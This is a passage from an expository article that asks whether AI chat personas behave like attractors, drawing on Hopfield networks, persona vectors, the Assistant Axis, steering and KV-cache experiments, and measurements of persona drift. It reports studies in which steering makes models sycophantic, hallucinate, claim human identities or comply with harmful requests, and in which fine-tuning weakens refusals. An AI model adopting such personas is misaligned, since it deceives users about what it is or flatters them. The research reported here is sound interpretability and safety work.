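The versions of YAR's document were much closer to one another than to the other agents' documents. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 0.0070 among the YAR versions and 0.0221 between YAR and the other agents. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.0027 and 0.0075. The difference was clear at all three layers in both models. It remained when Vasilenko gave other agents documents with the same headings, length and command format as YAR's, so it came mainly from the content.

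The difference vanished when Vasilenko used only the last token's activations. At layer 8 of Llama, the average distance was 0.234 among the YAR versions and 0.238 between agents. Shortening the documents to 512 or 256 tokens did not restore the difference. He ran this check only on Llama. His explanation is that the last token's activations mostly encode what comes next in the text, while information about the agent is spread over the whole document. If reading the document had put the model into a stable YAR state, some trace of that state should have been present at the last token, where the model is about to continue the text.

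Other results also suggest that the measurements describe the documents more than a state of the model:

- Paraphrases of a financial analyst's document clustered too. YAR's versions were somewhat closer together, but YAR's document was also about four times as long.
- In Gemma, the distances among the YAR versions fell by 23% between layers 8 and 24, but the distances between YAR and the other agents fell by 30%. The deeper layers brought all the documents closer together, not just those with the same identity.
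- A five-sentence summary of YAR's document was much closer to the centre of the cluster than random excerpts of the same length. But at layer 24 of Llama it was still about ten times as far away as the full versions typically were from one another. A Hopfield network would have completed a good enough fragment.
- When Vasilenko put a research paper about YAR after the identity document, the distance from the centre rose from 0.006 to 0.083. The extra text changed the average, as it would for any document.

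Vasilenko also tried steering Llama with the difference between YAR's average activations and those of the other agents. On five test questions, mild steering raised a score for YAR-like behaviour from 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 when the model had the full document. Stronger steering lowered the score, and the strongest made the answers incoherent. He treats this result as exploratory. He describes his main finding as a "geometric claim" about where documents lie, rather than a "dynamical claim" that something pulls activations to a fixed point.

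### The conversation as a loop

A chat model applies one rule repeatedly during a conversation, because the same network produces every token and each token is added to its input. A character that the model adopts in one reply can therefore affect the next reply.

Loops of this kind can settle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts soon fell into short repeating cycles, and switching between prompts or models disturbed the cycles only slightly. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) rates an attractor's strength from 0 (no attraction) to 1 (an ideal attractor). It estimates each attractor's strength and location from the first 10 rounds of rewriting, and its predictions roughly matched the texts after 50 rounds.

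In these experiments, each new text replaced the previous one, whereas a chat keeps the old text and its entries in the KV cache. A Hopfield network can correct a wrong unit by flipping it back, but a chat model can't revise an earlier reply and can only add text that outweighs it.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows that models can work out a conclusion while reading a text and store it in the cache entries of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. In one test, the text contained a rule that an order could be cancelled only if its status was "pending", followed later by a decision about a particular order. Li changed the status in the cache without recomputing the entries for the text after it. Models that answered without first reasoning in writing still decided according to the old status, because the later entries already held the conclusion. Adding a short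 correction at the end of the text did change the decision. If models store conclusions about character in the same way, a message that changes the persona could keep its influence through many later entries, even if the model no longer attended to the message itself.

Random token sampling also limits how permanent a basin can be. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats all the text in a model's context window as a single state, with fixed probabilities for what comes next. It proves that if such a model generated text forever without a user, the long-run frequency of each state would not depend on the starting text. This means the model would eventually leave any basin. In a conversation, a basin can only be a set of states that the model rarely leaves within a realistic length of time. The starting text may still affect the output for a very long time, and a larger context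 window prolongs this effect.

### What carries a persona from one reply to the next

Beckmann and Butlin looked for the persona in the conversation loop with two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used the conversation in which a user gradually leads the model to speak as Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious, and tracked the change by measuring activations along the Assistant Axis.

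In the first experiment, they compared an ordinary run with one in which they held the activations near the Assistant's usual values only while the model was writing. The two runs moved apart during the model's replies, as expected. During the user's messages, the measurements were nearly identical, although the model was speaking as Aura in one run and as the Assistant in the other. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis represents the user at those points. The model therefore doesn't seem to hold its persona steadily along this axis throughout a conversation, and has to re-establish it when it begins a new reply.

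In the second experiment, they tested whether it does so by drawing on the cache. They took a finished Aura conversation and left its words unchanged, but edited the keys and values stored for the model's own replies, moving them about 15% towards the Assistant in layers 32 to 47. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. Another model rated the answers to 12 further questions from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

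This is good evidence that the stored activations affect which persona speaks next. It does not show that Aura or the Assistant is an attractor, because Beckmann and Butlin did not report whether the edited model stayed with the Assistant or went back to Aura as the conversation continued. They call both experiments preliminary.

In ordinary use, everything the cache holds about a model's earlier persona can also be recomputed from the conversation's text. When a conversation moves to a different server, the provider usually rebuilds the cache by running the model over the text again, which gives almost exactly the same activations. The same text can come with different caches only if somebody has altered the activations. An experimenter who steers a model and then stops can therefore rebuild the cache from the text to find out where a lasting effect comes from. If the effect disappears,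 it depended on the old cache.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pushing a model's activations with changing its K/V cache. They told Llama 3.1 8B to be a terse, experienced nurse, and tried to turn it into an anxious programming student. When they pushed the activations at layer 24 or 28 towards the student, the activations moved back by almost exactly the same amount at the next token. They call this a restoring response.

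The design of a transformer already predicts this return, though it looks like a marble rolling back to the bottom of its cup. The model computes each token's activations afresh, and layer 28 takes no input from the layers above it. A push applied at the end of layer 28 can therefore affect that layer's activations for the next token only by changing which token the model chooses. The return would happen whether or not the nurse persona was an attractor, so a convincing test has to follow the character of the replies over many tokens.

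Changes to the cache had more effect. Sun and colleagues replaced the nurse's keys and values in layers 9 to 20 with those from a run in which the model played the student. The model then used about 15 of the student's typical expressions, such as "um" and "oh no", per 100 words, and its language stayed reasonably varied. The same replacement in layers 1 to 8 matched the student's cache at least as closely in those layers, but produced none of the expressions. Activations can therefore resemble a persona's without the persona appearing in the text. Mixing the two caches in layers 9 to 20 gave intermediate results, and the stronger of two mixes produced more of the student's expressions. Taken alone, this fits a sliding scale better than separate basins, but it comes from one pair of personas and replies of at most 50 tokens.

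### The weights during training

Training resembles a Hopfield network in another way. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its training examples. The loss is like the network's energy, and a basin would be a set of starting weights from which training leads to the same character.

The loss depends on data that developers can change, unlike the energy of a Hopfield network. New training data can turn a low point in the loss into a slope, so a character that was stable under the old data may not be stable under the new. When training stops, the weights stay wherever they are, so their staying there doesn't show that a character attracts them. To test for attraction, researchers have to keep training after the push, or start from different weights or data and see whether the results converge.

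Changes to the weights can also act within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple form of fine-tuning can learn to add the same vector to the residual stream at every token. If that vector points along a persona vector, the fine-tuned model behaves as if someone were constantly steering it. The model might then keep its new character because of this constant steering, without being in a basin.

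### What a transformer lacks

Hopfield's proof that his network must settle into a stable state depends on pairs of units influencing each other equally. In a transformer, influence runs one way, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. Researchers know of no energy function that must decrease as a conversation goes on. A chat model may still settle, as most of Hopfield's networks with unequal weights did, but only experiments can show whether it does.

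Experiments on chat models are harder to interpret than those on a Hopfield network. An experimenter who stores patterns in a Hopfield network knows where its memories should be and can measure how far each recall is from them. Nobody knows in advance where a chat model's personas should be. Researchers estimate a persona's location by averaging activations, but any group of similar texts has an average, so finding one doesn't show that there is an attractor there.

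Despite these differences, the conversation loop is the best place to look for personas as attractors, because an experimenter can push the model, stop, and watch its later replies. Steering is a cleaner way to push than a persuasive message, which stays in the context after the experimenter stops. But the replies the model wrote under steering also stay there, and they may be enough to keep the new character going. Studies of fine-tuning can test the separate claim that some characters act as attractors for the model's weights.

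## Do steering vectors reveal separate personas or a continuous range?

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, at a strength researchers can vary. As the strength changes, the model's average behaviour usually changes gradually, which suggests a continuous range of characters. But most published results are averages, and an average can change gradually even if every reply belongs to one of two distinct characters.

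### How researchers make and use a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. Their method starts from a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The researchers collect a chat model's answers to the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to show the trait and the other telling it to avoid the trait. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

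persona vector = average with the trait − average without the trait

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, and leaves a direction from one kind of answer to the other. It gives a direction whether the activations form two separate clusters or one continuous range, so finding a persona vector isn't evidence for either view.

To monitor a trait, researchers measure how far a reply's activations lie along the trait's vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes this as s = ⟨a, v⟩, multiplying each entry of the activations a by the matching entry of the vector v and adding the products. To steer the model, they replace the activations h at one layer with h + αv for every token. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

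Chen and colleagues made vectors for seven traits in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the main three were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (confidently stating invented facts). Adding a vector brought out its trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Movement along the vectors also predicted how fine-tuning on narrow data would change a model's personality.

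Chen and colleagues also proposed steering a model during fine-tuning, which they call preventative steering. For example, if the training data contain many sycophantic answers, developers can add, during training, a vector that makes the model sycophantic. Fitting those answers then requires less change to the weights in that direction. After developers remove the vector, the model should be less sycophantic than if they had trained it without steering.

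Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the original extraction method on the same two models and a larger Qwen. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinating answers raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the final scores ranged from 28% for sycophancy to 95% for hallucination, both in Llama. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. Subtracting the vectors from the original models while they wrote brought both traits below 6%, but in Llama the hallucination vector also cut the text's coherence to 40%. The two methods started from different models, so these figures don't show which works better.

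The vectors also changed behaviour they were not meant to change. In the smaller Qwen, preventative steering against hallucination lowered the hallucination score only to 77%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the model's refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on refusal, which differed between models and tests. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a milder case, in which steering a model towards nervousness also made it somewhat more careless. Traits would move together like this whether the model had separate characters, each with its own set of traits, or continuous scales that overlap.

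### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 replies. One question asked how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work. The researchers discarded replies that were not in character and averaged the activations of the rest, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, each a point in activation space.

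They then used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the points. This method finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first four of these directions, called components, covered 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma. Qwen needed 8 and Llama 19, which is still very few for a space with thousands of dimensions. In ordinary chat replies, the components account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax.

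The first component is nearly the same in all three models. It runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The later components differ more. In Qwen and Llama, for example, the second runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles.

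On the first component, the default Assistant lies at the consultant's end, 3% of the roles' full range from the edge. On each of the next nine components, it is between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer edge. Its position on the first component is consistent with either an attractor or one end of a continuous scale. The Assistant has close neighbours at that end, including the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer.

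Lu and colleagues calculate the Assistant Axis at each layer by subtracting the average of all the full role-play vectors from the default Assistant's average activations. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models, where 1 would mean the same direction. They recommend this definition over the first component because the main difference between roles might be something else in another model. They also call the assumption that a straight line can represent the Assistant "likely flawed", since parts of the character may be nonlinear or stored only in the weights.

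Much of this arrangement seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues ran replies from the chat version of Gemma through the base version, the first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the chat version. Both versions processed the same text, which could account for part of the match. Steering the base models gives better evidence. When the researchers pushed the activations of base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant, the models completed phrases such as "My job is to" with more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual callings.

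*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that persona vectors for single traits appear early in pre-training, and that many of these early vectors can still steer the finished chat model. An exception was the evil vector in Apertus-8B, which had almost no effect on the chat model when taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training. Post-training therefore seems to place the Assistant among characters that the base model already represents. It may also make that position more stable, but we can't tell from the positions alone.

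### Pushing a model along the Assistant Axis

To test whether the axis controls behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and debugger, which unsteered models usually play only partially. They combined each role with four prompts and five questions such as "Who are you?", and steered the models away from the Assistant at every token. Another model classified each reply as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character such as "AccountBot", or a speaker with a mystical voice.

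Steering made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it claimed to be C-17, a coder who prayed to "the god of the code".

Llama was the most likely to abandon the Assistant persona, and it adopted human and nonhuman characters equally often. Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman ones. Qwen was the most likely to describe itself as human, often with a birthplace and years of experience. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma both switched to a theatrical voice and mystical, poetic prose. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that this may be what average role-playing looks like at its extreme. The voice might also be an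 unintended character, like a spurious state in a Hopfield network.

Steering in the opposite direction made the models less likely to obey prompts that assign them a harmful character, so the axis has a causal effect on which character the model adopts. It is harder to tell from these results whether the model changes character gradually or abruptly, partly because the judge gave each reply exactly one label. It would have reported separate kinds of speaker even if they blended into one another. Questions like "What is your name?" also make gradual change hard to detect, because few answers fall between "Qwen" and "Alex Carter".

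### What basins predict under a constant push

The steering in these experiments stays on for as long as the model is writing. This is like tilting an egg box with a marble in one of its cups, rather than nudging the marble once. A slight tilt holds the marble a little way up the side of its cup, and a slightly steeper one holds it a little higher, until the tilt is steep enough that the marble rolls over the ridge. A basin therefore allows gradual change under steering until the steering is strong enough to push the model out of it.

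The small network with two stored patterns, −1 and +1, gives a numerical example of this. The table shows where the state settles when β is 2, the state starts on the negative side, and a constant push is added before every update.

| Push | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point | −0.96 | −0.93 | −0.87 | −0.80 | +0.99 |

The first four pushes together move the resting point by only 0.16, and the next small increase moves it by 1.79. When the push is then reduced to 0.2, the state shows hysteresis: it stays positive, at +0.98, although the same push had earlier left it at −0.87. With β set to 0.5, there are no separate basins, and the same pushes move the state gradually from 0 to 0.28. It returns to 0 once they stop.

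A good test would therefore be to raise the steering strength in small steps within one conversation and then lower it again. If personas are basins, the model should return to the Assistant at a lower strength than the one at which it left. Without basins, its behavior at a given strength should be the same in both directions, apart from the influence of what it has already written. Lu and colleagues compared separate replies at different fixed strengths, which can reveal a jump but not hysteresis.

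Very strong steering can't show whether personas are separate or continuous, because it damages the model's writing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that as steering strength increased, the target trait became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell steadily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that when steering is weak, the loss of performance grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. Plotted against steering strength, the loss forms a valley with the unsteered model at the bottom. This valley resembles the energy landscape of a Hopfield network, but nothing moves the activations downhill in it. It shows only that the model predicts text best without steering.

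### How averages hide separate states

Averaged over enough questions, a model's sycophancy score can rise smoothly with steering strength even if the model has only two ways of answering, one that scores 0 and one that scores 100. Steering switches the answers to some questions from 0 to 100 at a low strength and to others at a higher one. When six answers out of ten have switched, the average is 60, although no answer scores anywhere near 60.

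*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much single answers can differ from the average. Its controller adjusts a model's activations to produce a requested average level of a trait. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, the averages on new questions rose steadily, with requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 giving 10, 38, 61 and 78. But on one question, about whether smartphones make people worse at coping with boredom, the four answers scored 15, 83, 86 and 84. The model called the subject one of great interest and debate at the lowest setting, and said it couldn't agree more at the next.

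Other answers land in between. When a user suggested to Qwen3-8B that modern architecture lacks charm, its answers at the same four requests scored 0, 27, 78 and 84. The answer that scored 27 praised the question and sympathised with the view without fully endorsing it. Jin and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to read, and each is a single sample, so they show only that both patterns occur. The full set of scores at each strength would be more informative, because two separate states would produce two peaks with few scores between them, while a continuous range would produce one peak that moves as the strength changes.

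Even a middling score for a single answer can be an average. In this study, the judge model assigned a probability to each possible score, and the researchers took the weighted mean. The result would therefore be 50 whether the judge split the probability evenly between 0 and 100 or put it all on 50, rating the answer half sycophantic.

The measurement can also make a gradual change in the model look like a jump. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model towards extraversion and had it choose the five statements out of ten that described it best. Its choices changed in steps, which the paper attributes to the format, since a model can't choose half a statement. When the prompt also described an extroverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. The description stayed in the context throughout and may have held the character in place, although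 a basin would also produce a flat stretch like this.

Gradual change in one trait is compatible with separate personas, because Beckmann and Butlin's regions allow changes of mood within a persona. An Assistant that flatters a little more is still the Assistant, so deciding between separate personas and a continuous range requires experiments that move a model all the way to another character.

### Why principal components can't show attraction

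Principal component analysis has a similar limitation, because it uses only the variance of the points along each direction and the covariance between directions. Suppose half the roles lie at −1 on some scale and half at +1, with none in between. The variance is 1. It is also 1 if the roles are spread evenly from −1.73 to +1.73, so the analysis treats the two cases alike even though only the first has a gap.

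Plotting the points can reveal a gap, but each of Lu and colleagues' points is an average over many replies, and averaging can fill real gaps. If a model played a demon as a cruel tyrant in half its replies and as a charming trickster in the rest, the demon's point would fall between the two, possibly where the activations never occur. An uneven list of roles can also create false gaps, since a list with many professions and few monsters will produce a dense cluster of professions.

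Attraction describes how a state moves over time, but these points are static. A prompt assigned the model each role and stayed in its context while it answered. Reordering the replies would not change any component.

### Clusters, curves and plateaus

Researchers have since found that persona space is less even than a set of straight scales would suggest. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions and averaged the activations for each description. These averages lay close to a curved surface of 15 to 23 dimensions within the higher-dimensional activation space. Professional roles such as teachers and doctors formed dense clusters, while fictional characters and rare combinations of traits were more isolated.

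Separate basins would produce dense clusters with emptier space around them, but the choice of characters could also explain this pattern. 500 of the descriptions came from literature, and the researchers had favoured unusual characters, who were likely to have few neighbours. The surface can't reveal a gap either, because Xu and colleagues traced it by linking each character to its nearest neighbours, however far away, and such links can cross empty space.

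Their steering results fit a continuous range better than separate personas. They tried to turn one character gradually into another, first along a straight line through activation space and then along the curved surface. For the pairs where the two routes differed most, 52% of the changes in Llama's personality scores were in the right direction on the straight line, compared with 69% on the curved surface. On some straight paths, the scores stayed level for a while or went back and forth. The improvement on the curved surface suggests that much of this irregularity came from the route, although level stretches are one of the signs of a basin. Replies from the same intermediate point were also more alike on the curved route, with an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.58 on the straight one. They would probably have been less alike if the model had been switching between the two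 original characters.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, object to treating persona vectors as sliders. They tested 53 traits and called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started lower and gained at least 10 points, and an intractable one started low and barely moved or gave no usable vector. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 natural. On a plot of starting score against gain, most traits fell into two clusters.

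The clusters are weaker evidence for separate states than they appear. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so high starting scores necessarily come with small gains. Zeng and colleagues also steered only towards each trait. They would have needed to steer away from patience or curiosity to learn whether a model resists losing them.

They then steered Qwen towards two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, meaning both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. No pair that included a natural trait collapsed. If the traits were independent sliders, they wouldn't interfere like this. But both vectors were applied at full strength, and their combined size may simply have disrupted the model. The experiment also doesn't show that the model settled into some other stable character when a pair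 collapsed.

The clearest claim of basins in activation space concerns languages rather than characters. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions that attract activations and correct errors in them as they pass through the layers. Its steering method moves activations from one basin to another instead of adding a fixed amount, and was better than fixed-strength steering at switching a model between English and Chinese. Separate basins are plausible for languages because prose that mixes English and Chinese is rare. Characters blend much more easily, and the training data contain plenty of blends, such as sarcastic teachers.

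## Is persona drift a slide out of a stable state?

Steering changes a model's internals, but ordinary conversation can also cause persona drift, in which the model moves away from its default character. If the Assistant is a basin, the model should resist this drift until it crosses the basin's edge. Most of the measurements look more like a steady offset, in which a given kind of conversation keeps the model at a given distance from its default.

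### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues measured drift in the three models they had used to map characters. They invented 20 users, five for each of four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. One user was a graduate student who turned to a chat model late at night with fears about a thesis. Each user had 20 topics to discuss, which made 100 conversations of each kind. Another language model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) played the user for up to 15 turns. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of the replies and measured where the average fell along the Assistant Axis.

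The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the Assistant's usual range, but ended up much further away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

The simulated users were told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior", so they weren't neutral. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently. A simulated user can also drift. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model played the user while the assistant's side followed a fixed script. The model's activations became less typical of a user as the conversation went on, so some of the movement in Lu and colleagues' conversations may have begun on the user's side.

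A position on the axis also doesn't identify a persona. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of 275 roles for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

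### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used a regression to predict the position of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position. Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to be near the Assistant. Replies to emotional disclosures, and to demands such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out", tended to be further away.

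The same messages explained only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before.

A model with no memory of its position would also produce the low figure, so the figure does not by itself show that something in the model resists being moved. Suppose the variance in position is 1, with 0.65 due to the latest message and 0.35 to fresh noise. Suppose also that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, since people tend to stay on a subject.

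- The change between two replies includes the difference between two message effects, with a variance of 2 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65.
- It also includes the difference between two lots of noise, with a variance of 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, so the total variance of the change is 1.35.
- The covariance between the latest message's effect and the change is 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.325.
- The share of the change that the latest message explains is 0.325² ÷ (0.65 × 1.35), or about 12%.

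The share is small because the regression used only the latest message, while the change depends just as much on the one before it.

However, the two regressions don't show that a model lacks memory. To test that, Lu and colleagues would have had to include the message and the previous position in the same regression and see whether the previous position still helped predict the next one. As they point out, the message can also carry information about the past, because users respond to what the model has just written. If a mystical reply leads to a mystical question, the question will seem to explain a position that the model had already reached.

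### A one-line model of drift

A simple equation makes the possibilities easier to compare:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + k(r − xₜ₋₁) + mₜ + eₜ

Here xₜ is the model's position at turn t, r is its resting point, mₜ is the push from the user's message and eₜ is noise. The strength of the pull, k, is the share of its displacement from r that the model undoes each turn. If k is 0, nothing pulls the model back and every push adds to the last. If k is 1, the strongest pull that doesn't overshoot, the previous position cancels out of the equation. The model then starts each turn from its resting point, which is the same as having no memory of its previous position.

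The calculation above used a k of 1. With a k of 0.5, the model carries half of its displacement into the next turn, but the equation can give almost the same results. If successive message effects have a correlation of 0.75 and there is a suitable amount of noise, the latest message explains 65% of the position and 10% of the change. We therefore can't infer the strength of the pull from Lu and colleagues' figures.

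The next table shows three kinds of drift, without noise. In each, the Assistant's resting point is 0, and the user pushes the model by −1 at every turn for ten turns, then stops. In the last row, the pull is toward 0 while the model is above −1.8, and toward a second resting point at −6 when it is below −1.8.

| Kind of drift | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
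| Steady offset (k = 0.5) | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Slide (k = 0) | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Escape (k = 0.5, two resting points) | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −6.5 | −7.9 | −6.1 |

With a steady offset, the model's position levels off where the pull back toward its resting point balances the user's push, and the model returns once the push ends. In a slide, the model keeps moving for as long as the user pushes, then stays where it is. An escape looks the same as an offset for the first four turns. Then the model moves a long way, although the messages have become no stronger, and remains near the second resting point. A slide can be slow if each push is small.

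Only an escape would show that the model had left one basin for another, and the curves published by Lu and colleagues can't show whether one happened. Each curve is an average over up to 100 conversations, so it would fall gradually even if every escape were sudden, as long as the escapes came at different turns. The later points also cover only the conversations that lasted that long. Even within a single conversation, a sudden drop could be a response to a more provocative message rather than an escape.

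### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They studied how well models stick to a task rather than to a character. In one test, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user asked for personal anecdotes and a more conversational style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

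The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. In the customer test, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered these averages by 6% to 12%. This is good evidence that errors don't have to keep accumulating, at least over short conversations.

Dongre and colleagues also claim to have found a restoring force. They plotted each change in divergence against the divergence just before it and fitted a straight line. The slope was negative, so divergence tended to fall after it had been high. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variance in the changes.

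Rolls of a die would give nearly the same result. After a six, the next roll is usually lower, although nothing pulls the rolls towards their average. For any series of independent values, the expected slope is −1 and the line explains half of the variance. The restoring force that Dongre and colleagues report for this model is therefore what we would expect if its divergence at each turn were independent of its divergence at the turn before.

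Some of their other slopes are hard to interpret. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this means each departure from the resting level is followed by one about 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction, so the model would never settle. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, too few for a reliable estimate.

### The same question after different conversations

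A better test of memory is to ask the same question after different conversations, so that the latest message can't explain any difference in the answers. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps. They copied a real session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 12 points and told the model in each copy to set the coding aside for an unrelated question. The full session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

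The main questions were about the model itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" For comparison, the same model also answered them after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the usual assistant manner. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically said it had no preferences. After the coding session, it might choose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

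Of the 23 models tested, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session. Among those tested at all 12 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an Nvidia model had the largest gap, 0.83, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. The context before the latest message therefore affects the answers of many models.

The timing looks more like an offset than a gradual slide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but also reached 0.68 by step 25. Ding and colleagues then repeated the measurements on 57 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 5, and found the gap already present at the first checkpoint. It shrank slightly afterwards, and no session showed a clear upward trend. Most of these measurements used a fixed amount of text, which could have hidden growth, but the pattern was the same when the models had the full history.

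The gap also did not depend on the path the conversation had taken. A shuffled version of the session, or a session on an unrelated project, changed the answers about as much as the original did. This suggests that the models were responding to the kind of text in their context, which acted as a continuing push because it stayed there. The belief-updating account also predicts this, since a long transcript of informal teamwork is evidence that the speaker has opinions about Python.

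Other details suggest that the change was mostly one of manner:

- Questions such as "Who are you?" produced a gap of only 0.09 on average in six models that drifted, compared with 0.61 for the questions about coding and the self. Beckmann and Butlin would probably call this a change of mood within the Assistant region.
- In the main comparison, every model read a transcript written by Claude, so models from other companies may have been copying Claude's voice. On the same model, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
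- The size of the gap depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the average over all the sessions was 0.17 points with the main judge but negative with another. The ranking of the models was more consistent.

The newest models differ from one another as much as the older ones do. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and almost zero for GPT-6.

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the Assistant. Qwen 3 32B stayed within the Assistant's range in their coding conversations, but it drifted in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions, which themselves push it towards the Assistant. Ding and colleagues removed that push by changing the subject, which may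 have exposed an effect that the coding questions had been masking. Their sessions were also much longer, but length probably matters less, since the gap appeared so early.

It's also unclear whether the two kinds of drift are the same. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis. The activations moved as intended, but the answers didn't become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. Ding and colleagues steered at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed to intervene at several to get useful effects. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a position on the axis as a complete measure of character.

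### Holding a model in place

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift, using a method they call activation capping. It changes the activations only when they fall too far towards the non-Assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

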